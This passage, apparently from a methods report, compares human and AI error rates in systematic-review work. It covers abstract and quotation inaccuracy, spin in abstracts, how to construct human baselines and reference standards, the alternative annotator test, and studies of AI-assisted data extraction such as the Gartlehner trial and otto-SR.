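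Conference abstracts are a different problem because investigators often present a trial before it has finished, so sample sizes later change for legitimate reasons. In one study of paediatric research that Li, Abbade and colleagues include, 59% of conference abstracts gave a different sample size from the later article, but only 5% reached a different conclusion about whether the treatment worked. *Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* found a similar pattern in 77 trials of inflammatory bowel disease. The outcome data for each treatment group matched in 39 trials, differed in 18, and were missing from the early report in 20. The conclusions matched in 75. None of the investigators explained the differences.

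A conference abstract is therefore a fair guide to what the investigators will conclude but a poor source of data for a meta-analysis. If the review team in the anxiety example had only the abstract, it could copy every number correctly and still enter figures that the investigators later replaced.

### Papers that misquote their sources

Even when an abstract is accurate, an author who cites the paper can misreport it. For example, Cowie and colleagues claim that a single extractor's error rate can reach 50%, but that figure goes back to a count of whole reviews with at least one error. Researchers call this a quotation error, even when nothing is quoted word for word, and use "citation error" for mistakes such as a misspelt author's name or a wrong page number.

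To measure quotation errors, checkers take a sample of references from published papers, look up each source and decide whether it supports the claim. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 such studies. It classed an error as major if the source was not at all in accordance with the claim. In the earliest study, for example, some authors had stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. A minor error leaves the meaning roughly intact, as when "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became "42 patients". These grades describe how well a claim matches its source. A major quotation error may not affect a paper's conclusions, so the rate of such errors should not be compared with the rate of major errors in data extraction.

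Ten years later the same researchers updated their analysis in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025).

| | 2015 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| All quotation errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

The rate of quotation errors has stayed flat since the 1980s. Almost all of the apparent improvement comes from a change in denominator, because the first analysis mostly counted errors per reference and the update counted them per quotation. Papers cite each reference 1.56 times on average, which makes the rate per quotation lower. If a paper cites 100 references a total of 156 times and gets 25 of those citations wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies per quotation,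 they got 17.0%.

The new figure may be too low. For 22 of the 46 studies, the number of quotations had not been reported, so Baethge and Jergas estimated it by multiplying the number of references by 1.56. If the original checkers recorded only one error per reference, this method treats all the extra quotations as correct. Those 22 studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. Baethge and Jergas call their approach conservative. A reasonable human baseline would be that authors get between one in six and one in five quotations wrong, about half of them seriously. Results vary so much between studies that the error rate in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

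Checkers agree fairly well on whether a quotation is wrong, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it. But only one study in the 2015 analysis reported kappa separately by severity, and its kappa for minor errors was only 0.26. Studies also differ on whether citing a review article instead of the original research counts as a minor error. Major errors are therefore the better basis for comparing people with AI.

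The 2015 analysis also excluded references so faulty that nobody could find the source. Excluding them matters little for human authors, but language models sometimes invent references, so anyone comparing the two would have to treat untraceable references the same way for both.

### What counts as spin

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*, define spin as a way of reporting, intentional or not, that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show. Authors may spin their results because they want to influence readers, are copying others in their field, or don't know the standards. The definition covers only errors in the treatment's favour, so it excludes abstracts that mislead by making a good treatment sound useless.

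Yavchitz and colleagues identified 39 types of spin in systematic reviews, 21 of which can occur in the title or abstract. They fall into three groups: misleading reporting, misleading interpretation, and extrapolation beyond what the review studied. As an example of misleading reporting, the team cites a review whose abstract did not mention that only eight of its 36 trials contributed to the main result.

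The team invited 476 Cochrane editors and methodologists to sort the 21 types by how likely each was to distort a reader's interpretation, and used the answers of 122. Each person placed the types on a scale from −3 (less severe) to +3 (more severe). These nine types had the highest average scores.

| Type of spin in the abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conclusion recommends something for clinical practice that the findings do not support | 1.83 |
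| The title claims or suggests a benefit that the findings do not support | 1.43 |
| The abstract reports or stresses the measures of benefit that favour the treatment | 0.75 |
| The conclusion calls the treatment safe because of a non-significant result with a wide confidence interval | 0.46 |
| The conclusion claims a benefit although the included studies have a high risk of bias | 0.43 |
| The abstract reports or stresses the measures of harm that make the treatment look safe | 0.31 |
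| The conclusion applies the findings to a different treatment, such as one drug when the review covered a whole class | 0.19 |
| The conclusion claims an overall improvement in the disease from one specific outcome or a stand-in such as a blood test | 0.16 |
| The conclusion claims a benefit despite signs that unfavourable results went unreported | −0.12 |

The 21 averages add up to almost exactly zero, so the scores are relative. A score of −0.12 means the raters found a type less worrying than some others on the list, not that they found it harmless. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.5 points for most types. The first two types are clearly separated from the rest, but the order of the others is much less certain, since only 0.87 points separate third place from ninth. The raters also sorted descriptions rather than real abstracts, and the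 severity of a type can vary from one abstract to another. Yavchitz and colleagues point out that hiding a drug's effects on the heart is worse than hiding nausea, though both are the same type of spin.

The invented anxiety drug can illustrate the first and fourth types. Suppose the review team pooled five trials with 200 people each, copied every number correctly, and found a difference of 0.4 points. The side-effect figures are also invented.

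| Part of the abstract | Before | After adding spin |
|---|---|---|
| Results | In five trials with 1,000 adults, the drug lowered anxiety by 0.4 points more than placebo on a 56-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.4). Serious side effects occurred in 24 of 500 people on the drug and 16 of 500 on placebo (risk ratio 1.5, 0.8 to 2.8). | Identical |
| Conclusion about benefit | The trials do not show that the drug reduces anxiety, and any average benefit is likely to be small. | Doctors should consider this drug for adults with anxiety disorders. |
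| Conclusion about harm | The trials are too small to show whether the drug causes serious side effects. | The drug is a safe treatment. |

An examiner using Pitkin's method would find no deficiencies in either version. The spin is entirely in the conclusions, which the numbers don't support. The confidence interval for side effects includes both a small reduction in risk and a near tripling of it.

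Yavchitz and colleagues cite a published review that concluded that albumin, a protein given by drip to seriously ill patients, is safe. In the pooled trials, patients who received albumin died slightly more often than those who did not (risk ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.95 to 1.28). Among patients with burns, the ratio was 1.76 (0.91 to 2.78). These results leave open whether albumin increases deaths, so they do not show that it is safe.

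### From 10% to over 80%

Most research on spin in trials follows Boutron and colleagues (2010), who looked at 72 trials published in December 2006. None had a statistically significant difference in the primary outcome (the main result the trial was designed to measure). According to Li, Abbade and colleagues, Boutron's team found spin in the results section of 38% of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 58%.

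Other teams have since done the same in single specialties: cardiology (*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*), pediatric dentistry (*Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*), and obstetrics and gynecology (*Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology*). The main source for studies that did not assign treatments at random is *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015).

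Spin is also common in systematic reviews, which are meant to correct for the enthusiasm of individual investigators. *Spin in Systematic Reviews of Rehabilitation Journals Was High Prevalence* (2025) examined 200 reviews from 2020 to 2022 and found spin in 75.5% of the abstracts and 77.0% of the main texts. Misleading interpretation was by far the most common kind. Reviews that used PRISMA 2020, a reporting guideline, had lower odds of spin in the abstract (odds ratio 0.39). The guideline may reduce spin, or careful authors may be more likely to use one. van Hoesel, in *A Brief Overview of Spin*, cites estimates of 67% for abstracts of reviews of treatments for cannabis use disorder and 46% for abstracts of reviews of diagnostic test studies in high-impact journals.

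| Sample | Abstracts | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a non-significant primary outcome, all fields | 72 | 58% (conclusions only) |
| The same, heart disease | 93 | 57% |
| The same, children's dentistry | 51 | 78% |
| The same, obstetrics and gynaecology | 59 | 37% |
| Non-randomised studies of treatments | 128 | 84% |
| Systematic reviews in rehabilitation | 200 | 75.5% |

The obstetrics figure comes from the paper's own counts, 22 abstracts out of 59. Its discussion section gives 33%.

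A 2017 systematic review of 35 reports on spin found an even wider range, which van Hoesel summarises as 9.6% to 83.6% of abstracts with spin, depending on the study. Some of this variation is real, since the three single-specialty trial samples used similar methods and the gap between obstetrics and children's dentistry is too large to be chance.

The reported rate also depends on the sample. Researchers usually look for spin in trials with a non-significant primary outcome, where they expect to find it. The dentistry team started with 182 abstracts, checked only the 51 that met this condition, and found spin in 40. That is 78% of the 51 but 22% of the original 182. The 131 unchecked abstracts may also contain spin, but quoting "78% of abstracts" as a figure for all dental trials is a quotation error. In psychiatry, *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions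 in psychiatry* instead examined papers that claimed a treatment worked and found overstated conclusions in about a third.

Definitions make an even larger difference. Lazarus and colleagues found at least one type of spin in 84% of their abstracts. The most common type, in 53%, was causal language, such as saying that a drug "increases" oxygen in the brain after a study of seven patients with no control group. Exaggerated wording appeared in 26%, and 27% neglected harms. Only 5.5% claimed an effect from a non-significant result, which is what many people would think of first as spin. The rate of spin in the same 128 abstracts could therefore be reported as 84% or 5.5%, depending on the definition. At the low end of the 2017 range, a study of lung cancer trials counted only abstracts whose conclusions conflicted with the rest of the article, so it would miss a paper that exaggerated to the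 same degree throughout.

Raters who apply the same definition to the same abstracts still disagree about where fair emphasis ends. Suppose two people each find spin in 50 of 100 abstracts, but only 35 abstracts are flagged by both. They agree on 70 of the 100, the 35 that both flagged and the 35 that neither did, which gives a kappa of 0.4. The prevalence is 35% if the team counts only the abstracts that both people flagged, but 65% if it counts those that either flagged. Most teams settle disagreements by discussion, which produces a single number but doesn't show how much the raters differed. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, a study of cancer trials, gives this difficulty as a reason why estimates vary, noting in its introduction that it is not always easy to tell a balanced presentation from an attempt to mislead.

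People might suspect drug companies of causing much of the spin, but van Hoesel cites studies that found no significant link with industry funding.

### Does spin change readers' minds?

The best-known test is a randomised trial by Boutron and colleagues (2014). They took abstracts containing spin from cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes and rewrote each one without the spin. 300 clinicians each read one abstract and rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Those who read a version with spin gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

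That is a modest effect, and the data are compatible with a negligible one. These readers were also unusually well qualified, since Boutron's team recruited them from among trial investigators, authors of trial reports and reviewers of grant applications. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, because they rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous, yet they still rated the treatments as more beneficial. (The news report *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, in The ASCO Post, has the design backwards. It describes the abstracts with spin as the rewritten ones.)

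A larger trial found no such effect. Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care doctors to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. The two groups' ratings of the treatment did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). The doctors who read the overstated conclusion rated its validity about one point lower.

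The results most likely differed because of what else the abstracts reported. Shinohara's team concluded that overstatement did not sway doctors when the abstract clearly reported the primary outcome. Readers can discount an overstated conclusion if they can see that the difference was 0.4 points on a 56-point scale, but they have nothing to check it against if the abstract mentions only a favourable secondary outcome. If this is right, selective reporting misleads readers more than an exaggerated conclusion does, although Cochrane's editors ranked unsupported recommendations as more severe than selective reporting. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, and the trials also differed in specialty, country and type of reader.

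The remaining trials are also split. Among those that found an effect, van Hoesel lists *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022), which used an abstract for a hypothetical trial. Those that found no effect include van Hoesel's own experiment with Bakker, *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts*, which used ten abstracts about behavioural treatments for depression.

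Spin in news stories seems to have a larger effect on the public. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Spin happens* (2019) describes three experiments with stories about medical studies. In the experiment on late-stage trials, people who read a story with spin rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2, while those who read a version without spin rated it at 4.9. Most members of the public know less than a cancer researcher does, so they are less able to question a confident headline.

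Adding caveats to an abstract may not do much to lower readers' confidence in the results. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, 300 readers saw an abstract with or without a section on the review's limitations. Their average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Counting misstatements and rating spin

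Pitkin's method, with few changes, can test whether an AI tool misstates research more often than people do. A checker traces each fact in the tool's summary to the full text, does the same for the published abstract, and compares the error rates. The checker should count errors per fact as well as per summary. Two checkers working separately on a subset can show whether the counts are repeatable, and Pitkin's kappa of 0.81 suggests they would be. The published abstract should not serve as the reference standard, because it may contain errors.

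No comparable count is possible for spin. In a fair test, at least two people would rate human and AI summaries by the same written definition, without knowing who or what wrote each one, and the report would include how often they agreed before any discussion. Without that agreement rate, a gap between spin rates of 40% for the AI and 55% for people could come entirely from the raters. The ratings should also cover understatement, which the usual definition of spin leaves out, or a tool could get a perfect score by calling every treatment unproven. Tests of language models as spin detectors also need to report agreement between the experts who label the abstracts. If their kappa is 0.4, a model's answer that differs from the label may be wrong, or it may match one expert's original rating.

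Raters also need to see the outcome data. If the AI receives only the spun abstract of the anxiety review and writes that the drug is safe and worth considering, its summary will pass a check against the abstract but still mislead the doctor who reads it. Giving the AI the full article does not reliably solve this, because authors spin their main texts about as often as their abstracts, at least in rehabilitation research. Raters therefore have to compare the summary's conclusions with the outcome data, and record spin carried over from the source separately from any exaggeration the AI added.

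## How is a human error baseline measured?

The error rate in a human baseline depends heavily on who does the work, what counts as a mistake, the conditions people work under and how good the reference standard is. Published reports often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for AI models that handle images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

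### Choosing the people

The most useful comparator is usually the process the AI would replace, which for many review teams is dual extraction. Covidence's *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* adopts this standard for the company's review software and defines the human baseline as the precision and recall of two independent reviewers working to consensus. The CESAR trial, which Gartlehner describes, compares every AI tool, including any that join later, with the same conventional workflow.

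Other comparators can lead to very different conclusions about an AI. The students in Tang and colleagues' study made errors in about 60% of trials when they extracted adverse events alone, while Xu and colleagues found errors in 17% of trials in published reviews. An AI with errors in 30% of trials would have about half the error rate of the students and nearly twice that of the published reviews.

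A published review is a convenient comparator because the data already exist and it represents what readers currently rely on. But the reviewers may have had months to work, and may have obtained unpublished numbers from the trial investigators that an AI reading only the article cannot find.

Some researchers use a much more demanding baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. This is a fair test of whether AI can beat a top expert, but the best of several attempts is partly luck. If ten equally skilled people each extracted 100 items with a true error rate of 10%, the best of them would typically make only five or six errors.

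At the other extreme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits research on general human abilities, but it would be a poor baseline for data extraction because few of those adults would ever be asked to extract data.

### Deciding what counts as an error

AI error rates, like human ones, depend on the unit of counting. The AI platform Elicit drafted the data extraction for the systematic review *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*. Its entries differed from the human ones in three of 15 studies, which is 20% of studies but only about 0.9% of fields. Rice and colleagues found 11% of data points wrong or missing, so Elicit looks worse when counted by study and much better when counted by field. Only the per-field rate uses the same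 unit as the 11%, and even that comparison is rough because a discrepancy may be the person's mistake.

Weighting errors by severity can reverse a result. Suppose a person makes ten errors in 100 items, one of them major, and an AI makes six, two of them major. If a major error counts as much as three lesser ones, the AI has 10 error points and the person has 12, so the AI does better. If it counts as much as ten, the AI has 24 and the person has 19, so the person does better. No weight is obviously right, so it is safer to report major errors separately, as the CESAR researchers plan to do.

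In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a presentation of guidance for reviewers and toolmakers, Thomas and Hair say that automated scoring of data extraction is difficult and that someone often has to review the errors by hand to determine their type and severity. Ideally, that person would not know which errors came from the AI.

Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. Covidence gives the example of a model with high average precision that does poorly on studies with complex or inconsistently reported treatments. The average is misleading if those studies have the most influence on a review's conclusions. Human averages can mislead in the same way, so a baseline should give separate error rates for easy and hard items.

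### The same papers, instructions and time

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. *TasteVal* also gave both the same limits on computing power and elapsed time, and paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand.

In data extraction, people and the AI can easily be given different conditions by accident. A person with the full article can see a results table that the AI's software has dropped. Someone who helped write the protocol may know that "anxiety score" means the total score and not a subscale, while the AI has only the wording on the form. The AI can also have an unfair advantage, since it may have seen the answers if its training data included the published review.

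Time is harder to equalise because an AI can finish in seconds, faster than any person could. Identical conditions make sense for comparing ability, but a team deciding whether to change its workflow needs to know how people and AI perform under real working conditions, and how long each takes. The CESAR researchers will measure the total time from the start of a task to a verified output, so the AI's total will include the time people spend checking its work.

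Performance also varies from one attempt to the next. In CESAR, the AI tools will repeat the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to show how stable their answers are. Similarly, a human baseline should include several people, because one person's error rate may reflect personal habits more than the procedure.

### When the reference standard is wrong

A baseline also needs correct answers to score against, and people usually supply those too. DESTINY's *Dealing with imperfections in validation data* points out that this human "ground truth" contains plain mistakes, and also judgements where a different answer would be equally justifiable.

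Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 1,000 items and the reference standard is right on 90%. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the results would be as follows.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Total** | **900** | **100** | **1,000** |

The AI and the reference agree only on the 855 items that both get right, so the AI scores 85.5%, and even a perfect AI would score only 90%. The apparent error rate of 14.5% is nearly three times the AI's true rate of 5%, because the AI is right in 95 of the 145 disagreements.

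Under these assumptions, researchers could calculate the AI's true accuracy by dividing its score by the accuracy of the reference (85.5 ÷ 90 = 95%). In practice, they rarely know how accurate the reference is or whether the errors are independent. The same AI could score anywhere from 85%, if it and the reference are never wrong on the same items, to 95%, if all its errors repeat errors in the reference.

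Scoring a second person against the same reference can rank that person above a more accurate AI, because people's errors often coincide. If the second person is also right on 90% of items and makes independent errors, the person scores 81% and the AI correctly ranks higher, at 85.5%. But if the person repeats 50 of the reference's 100 errors and makes 50 others elsewhere, the two agree on 900 of the 1,000 items. The person then scores 90%, while the AI still scores 85.5%.

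This problem also occurs outside medicine. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy studied ratings of classroom teaching, where even experts were very inconsistent, and found that standard measures could hide both the poor quality of the human ratings and the true quality of the models.

### Repairing the reference standard

The most direct remedy is enhanced human extraction, which means using more people, more experienced people or more time. On yes-or-no items, if three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right 97.2% of the time, rising to 99.1% with five people. In a 2026 presentation with Metzendorf on AI tools for evidence synthesis, *Developing, using, and evaluating the next generation of DESTs*, Callaghan notes that accuracy approaches 100% as a team adds people, but only if their errors are uncorrelated. If confusing wording misleads everyone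 on 4% of items, adding people cannot raise the reference's accuracy above 96%. The extra work is also expensive, and Thomas and Hair describe good reference data for extraction as time-consuming to obtain.

In blinded adjudication, someone compares the AI's answer and the human answer with the source without knowing which is which, so the reference standard gets the same scrutiny as the AI. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) shows why this matters in entity linking, where software matches a name in a text to the right entry in a database. People who checked the answers after the fact accepted the models' answers about as often as, or more often than, the supposed ground truth.

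An adjudicator, like a verifier, may accept a plausible wrong number from either the human or the AI. Blinding can fail if the AI's answers have a recognisable style. Adjudicators also disagree with each other. *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction* (2025) examined how consistently people judge AI extractions. The judges disagreed most about descriptions of the study population, where it is unclear how much detail is enough, but they also disagreed substantially about a simple two-way classification.

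Adjudicating only the disagreements takes less work. In the example above, it means checking 145 items instead of 1,000. It would also recover the AI's true accuracy, but only because the AI and the reference never give the same wrong answer. Suppose instead that 20 of the AI's 50 errors match errors in the reference, and that the other 30 are on items the reference got right. Nobody checks the 20 shared errors because the AI and the reference agree on them. The AI then scores 97% and the people score 92%, both two points too high.

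According to Callaghan, leaving the human errors uncorrected underestimates the AI's performance, while correcting only the disagreements overestimates it. The adjudicator will also make mistakes, so DESTINY adds a fourth human coder, as imperfect as the rest, in a simulation.

A partial solution is to give the adjudicator a random sample of the agreements mixed with the disagreements. In the last example, the AI and the reference agree on 890 items, 20 of which are wrong. Checking 250 of them should turn up five or six errors, enough to show that the scores are too high and roughly by how much. The check still misses any error that the adjudicator also makes.

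### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether an AI agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of the group does. This method needs no separate reference standard. They recommend at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cara, each judge the risk of bias in 100 trials, and an AI does the same. The test has five steps.

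1. Set Ana's answers aside. For each trial, count how many of the other two reviewers agree with Ana and how many agree with the AI.
2. Give the AI a point if it matches at least as many reviewers as Ana does, and give Ana a point if she matches at least as many as the AI does. Both get a point for a tie. Suppose they tie on 78 trials, the AI does better on 8 and Ana does better on 14. The AI then has 86 points out of 100 and Ana has 92.
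3. Subtract an allowance, called ε (epsilon), from Ana's share, because AI is cheaper than a person. Then use a paired t-test to see whether the AI's share is significantly higher than what remains. If ε is 0.2, the AI's 86% only has to beat 72%, and it does so easily (p = 0.002).
4. Repeat this for Ben and Cara, and correct the results for the fact that there are three tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of reviewers the AI has beaten. If it is at least half, the AI passes.

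The AI "beats" Ana here even though she did better than it more often than it did better than her. If ε were 0.1, the AI would not have beaten her (p = 0.2), so the choice of ε can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, partly because experts cost more to replace. They varied ε for four models on ten datasets. Below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset, and above 0.3, nearly all the models passed on every dataset.

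They also say that the choice of ε can depend on how serious mistakes would be. A wrong number in a review's main outcomes could affect treatment, which is a reason to set ε near zero. They set it to zero when asking whether an AI outperforms people.

The test has other weaknesses. Researchers could make an AI look good by comparing it with weak annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe their annotators and report how well the annotators agreed with each other. Ties also cause problems when one answer is very common. In one of their datasets, 89% of the ratings were the top score, and a model that gave the top score every time would have passed. They address this by giving more weight to items with rarer answers, which would also help with questions such as whether a trial stopped early.

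A more basic limitation is that the test treats the group as the best available guide to the truth. If all three reviewers enter a standard error as a standard deviation, an AI that converts it correctly loses to each of them on that item. If only two make this mistake, the AI ties with all three, so being right gives it no advantage. For teams with one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that compares the AI and some less experienced people with that expert, but the result then depends on the expert being right.

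The original test also works best when the same people answer every item, but in a large review different pairs often split up the papers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human answers each, replaces one of the three with the AI's answer, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so if human agreement is 0.80 on a scale like kappa's, the mixed group's agreement can fall to 0.78.

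In simulations with 200 items, where the right answers were known, the new test passed 98% of the AIs that were more accurate than the people and under 5% of those that were less accurate. However, an AI that answers at random can pass when agreement among the people is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. None of the datasets involved extracting data from trial reports, so reviewers cannot assume a similar pass rate for that task. Both tests work best with at least three human answers per item, one more than dual extraction normally produces.

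### Items with more than one right answer

Some disagreements between careful people cannot be settled, because several answers are defensible. Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues faced this problem in *OpenExtract* (2026), when they tested AI data extraction on a review of digital health. Two researchers extracted 15 items, such as the type of data a study used, from each of ten papers, choosing one or more answers from a list for each item. The team counted an AI answer as correct if either researcher had given it and as a false positive if neither had. They counted a miss only when both researchers had given an answer that the AI had not. Among the three models tested, the highest precision was 0.85 and the highest recall was 0.82.

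This rule is sensible but lenient. Suppose one researcher records "tabular" and "time-series" data and the other records only "tabular". An AI gets full marks whether it gives both answers or only "tabular". The same two researchers also cannot supply a human baseline, because the rule counts everything either of them wrote as correct. A baseline would require a third person, scored against the first two in the same way as the AI.

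Achterberg and colleagues measured agreement and found a kappa of 0.93 between the two researchers, but only 0.50 to 0.78 between a researcher and a model. This gap reflects the set-up as well as the ability of the models, because the conditions were unequal. The researchers had discussed how to interpret the items, and the prompts could not fully capture those discussions. The software also ignored figures and tables, and gave the models only the three passages that seemed most relevant to each item.

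When people disagree a lot, it can be worth collecting more answers per item, even if that means covering fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a framework for this trade-off. For example, a team that can collect 300 answers could have one person answer 300 items or three people answer 100 each. The first option covers more material, but only the second shows which items people disagree about. The team could then report error rates for the items with one right answer and agreement rates for the rest.

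### What a baseline report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, has a checklist for human baselines that covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, how they scored, and any differences between the human and AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that a report should define a correct answer and explain why the ground truth is valid. For AI tools in reviews, Thomas and Hair say to report how the data were selected and labelled, and recommend developing prompts on papers that are not used in the evaluation.

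The table combines these recommendations with the points above, using an invented test for the anxiety review. The people whose errors the team measures did not help make the reference standard.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| People | Six reviewers from three universities, all with at least three published reviews, recruited by email and paid |
| Procedure | Pairs extracted independently and reconciled their answers; a third reviewer settled what remained |
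| Papers | A random 40 of 160 trial reports, with supplements; the team developed the AI's instructions on ten others |
| Instructions and tools | The same form, definitions and two worked examples for people and AI |
| Time | No limit; a median of 52 minutes per person per report |
| AI system | Model, version, dates, full prompt and number of runs |
| Definition of an error | A wrong value or an omission; a mistake that causes others counts once |
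| Severity | Two people graded each error without knowing who or what made it |
| Reference standard | Two other reviewers extracted everything; an adjudicator checked all disagreements and a random sample of agreements |
| Agreement | Pairs agreed on 87% of items before reconciling |
| Human results | 96 of 2,800 items wrong (3.4%), nine of them major, in 27 of the 40 reports |
| Differences in conditions | The AI could not read two scanned supplements |

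A team might not have the resources to do all this for every review. If there is no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends explaining why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and describing what the researchers used instead. A review team could use a published error rate per item, as long as it comes from a study in which people did similar work under a similar procedure.

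## How does AI compare with people at extracting data?

Two large comparisons favour AI. In one, AI extraction checked by a person had slightly fewer errors than the usual human process. In the other, an automated system made about a third as many errors as graduate-level researchers. In other tests, AI tools got a quarter or more of the data items wrong, but most of those tests did not measure human error rates on the same papers.

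### AI with a human checker

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) describes a study within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one group, people extracted the data in the usual way. In the other, Anthropic's model Claude (versions 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data first and a person verified it. Adjudicators then assessed the results without knowing which method had produced which answer. The reviews supplied 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

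| | AI plus human checker (95% confidence interval) | People only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% (8.4 to 9.6) | 11.0% (10.4 to 11.7) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2 to 2.8) | 2.7% (2.4 to 3.1) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6 to 90.1) | 86.5% (85.7 to 87.3) |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% (99.0 to 99.4) | 98.9% (98.6 to 99.1) |

An average study had 148 items, so the AI-assisted method left about 13 errors per study and the human-only method about 16. Both methods left about four major errors per study. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study without any loss of accuracy, which is probably the more important result.

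The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The intervals are as wide as one would expect if the 9,341 items were independent, but extraction errors cluster in certain papers. With 148 items per study, a correlation of only 0.05 between errors in the same study would make the intervals nearly three times as wide, and the two methods' intervals would then overlap.

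The positive predictive values of 99% seem high for methods that got about one item in ten wrong. The published percentages imply that over 90% of the errors were counted as false negatives. Many of these were real omissions, the most common error in both groups. But some researchers also count wrong values as false negatives. If the adjudicators did so, fewer than 99% of the numbers in the finished table may have been right.

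The two methods' answers matched for 77.2% of items and differed for 22.8%. Their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of items the answers differed but neither counted as wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether answers matched, and how serious an error was, required subjective judgement. If the adjudicators looked only at the disagreements, the published error rates leave out any mistakes both methods made, which would make both rates too low.

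The trial's 9% error rate was for Claude plus a human checker, so it doesn't show how accurate Claude was alone, and a review team that uses an LLM without checking its work should not expect to match it. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, cross-checking removed about a third of the students' errors. If the trial's checkers did equally well, Claude's own error rate was about 13.5%, worse than the human-only 11.0%. If they caught half of its errors, the rate was 18%.

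The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that an LLM "can improve accuracy". The journal version says only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human-only extraction, a claim that fits the data better.

### otto-SR and the graduate researchers

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, a system that uses several LLMs to screen articles, extract data and assess the risk of bias. For extraction, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts each PDF into text, and OpenAI's o3-mini finds the data in that text (Cao, Arora and Cento, 2025, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*). No person corrects the output before scoring, so this is a test of AI alone.

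The test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven published reviews. otto-SR got 93.1% of them right and graduate-level researchers got 79.7%, so their error rates were 6.9% and 20.3%.

The reference standard began as the data the original reviewers extracted. Adjudicators then reassessed those data without knowing where each answer came from. This is fair to the human comparators only if the adjudicators reviewed their answers in the same way as the AI's. Suppose otto-SR and a graduate researcher each give a defensible answer that differs from the original review's. If the adjudicators see only otto-SR's answer, they may accept it and change the reference, while the researcher's answer still counts as wrong.

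The human baseline also looks weak. The study's original abstract describes the human procedure as a "traditional dual human workflow", and two people would normally have an error rate below 20.3%. The human-only group in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial had an error rate of 11.0%, and Rice and colleagues found about the same rate in uncorrected first extractions. Against an 11% baseline, otto-SR's lead would shrink from 13 percentage points to four. That comparison is rough, because the otto-SR test used about nine data points per study and the Gartlehner trial used 148. The nine may have been harder on average, in which case both the graduate researchers and otto-SR did better than their scores suggest.

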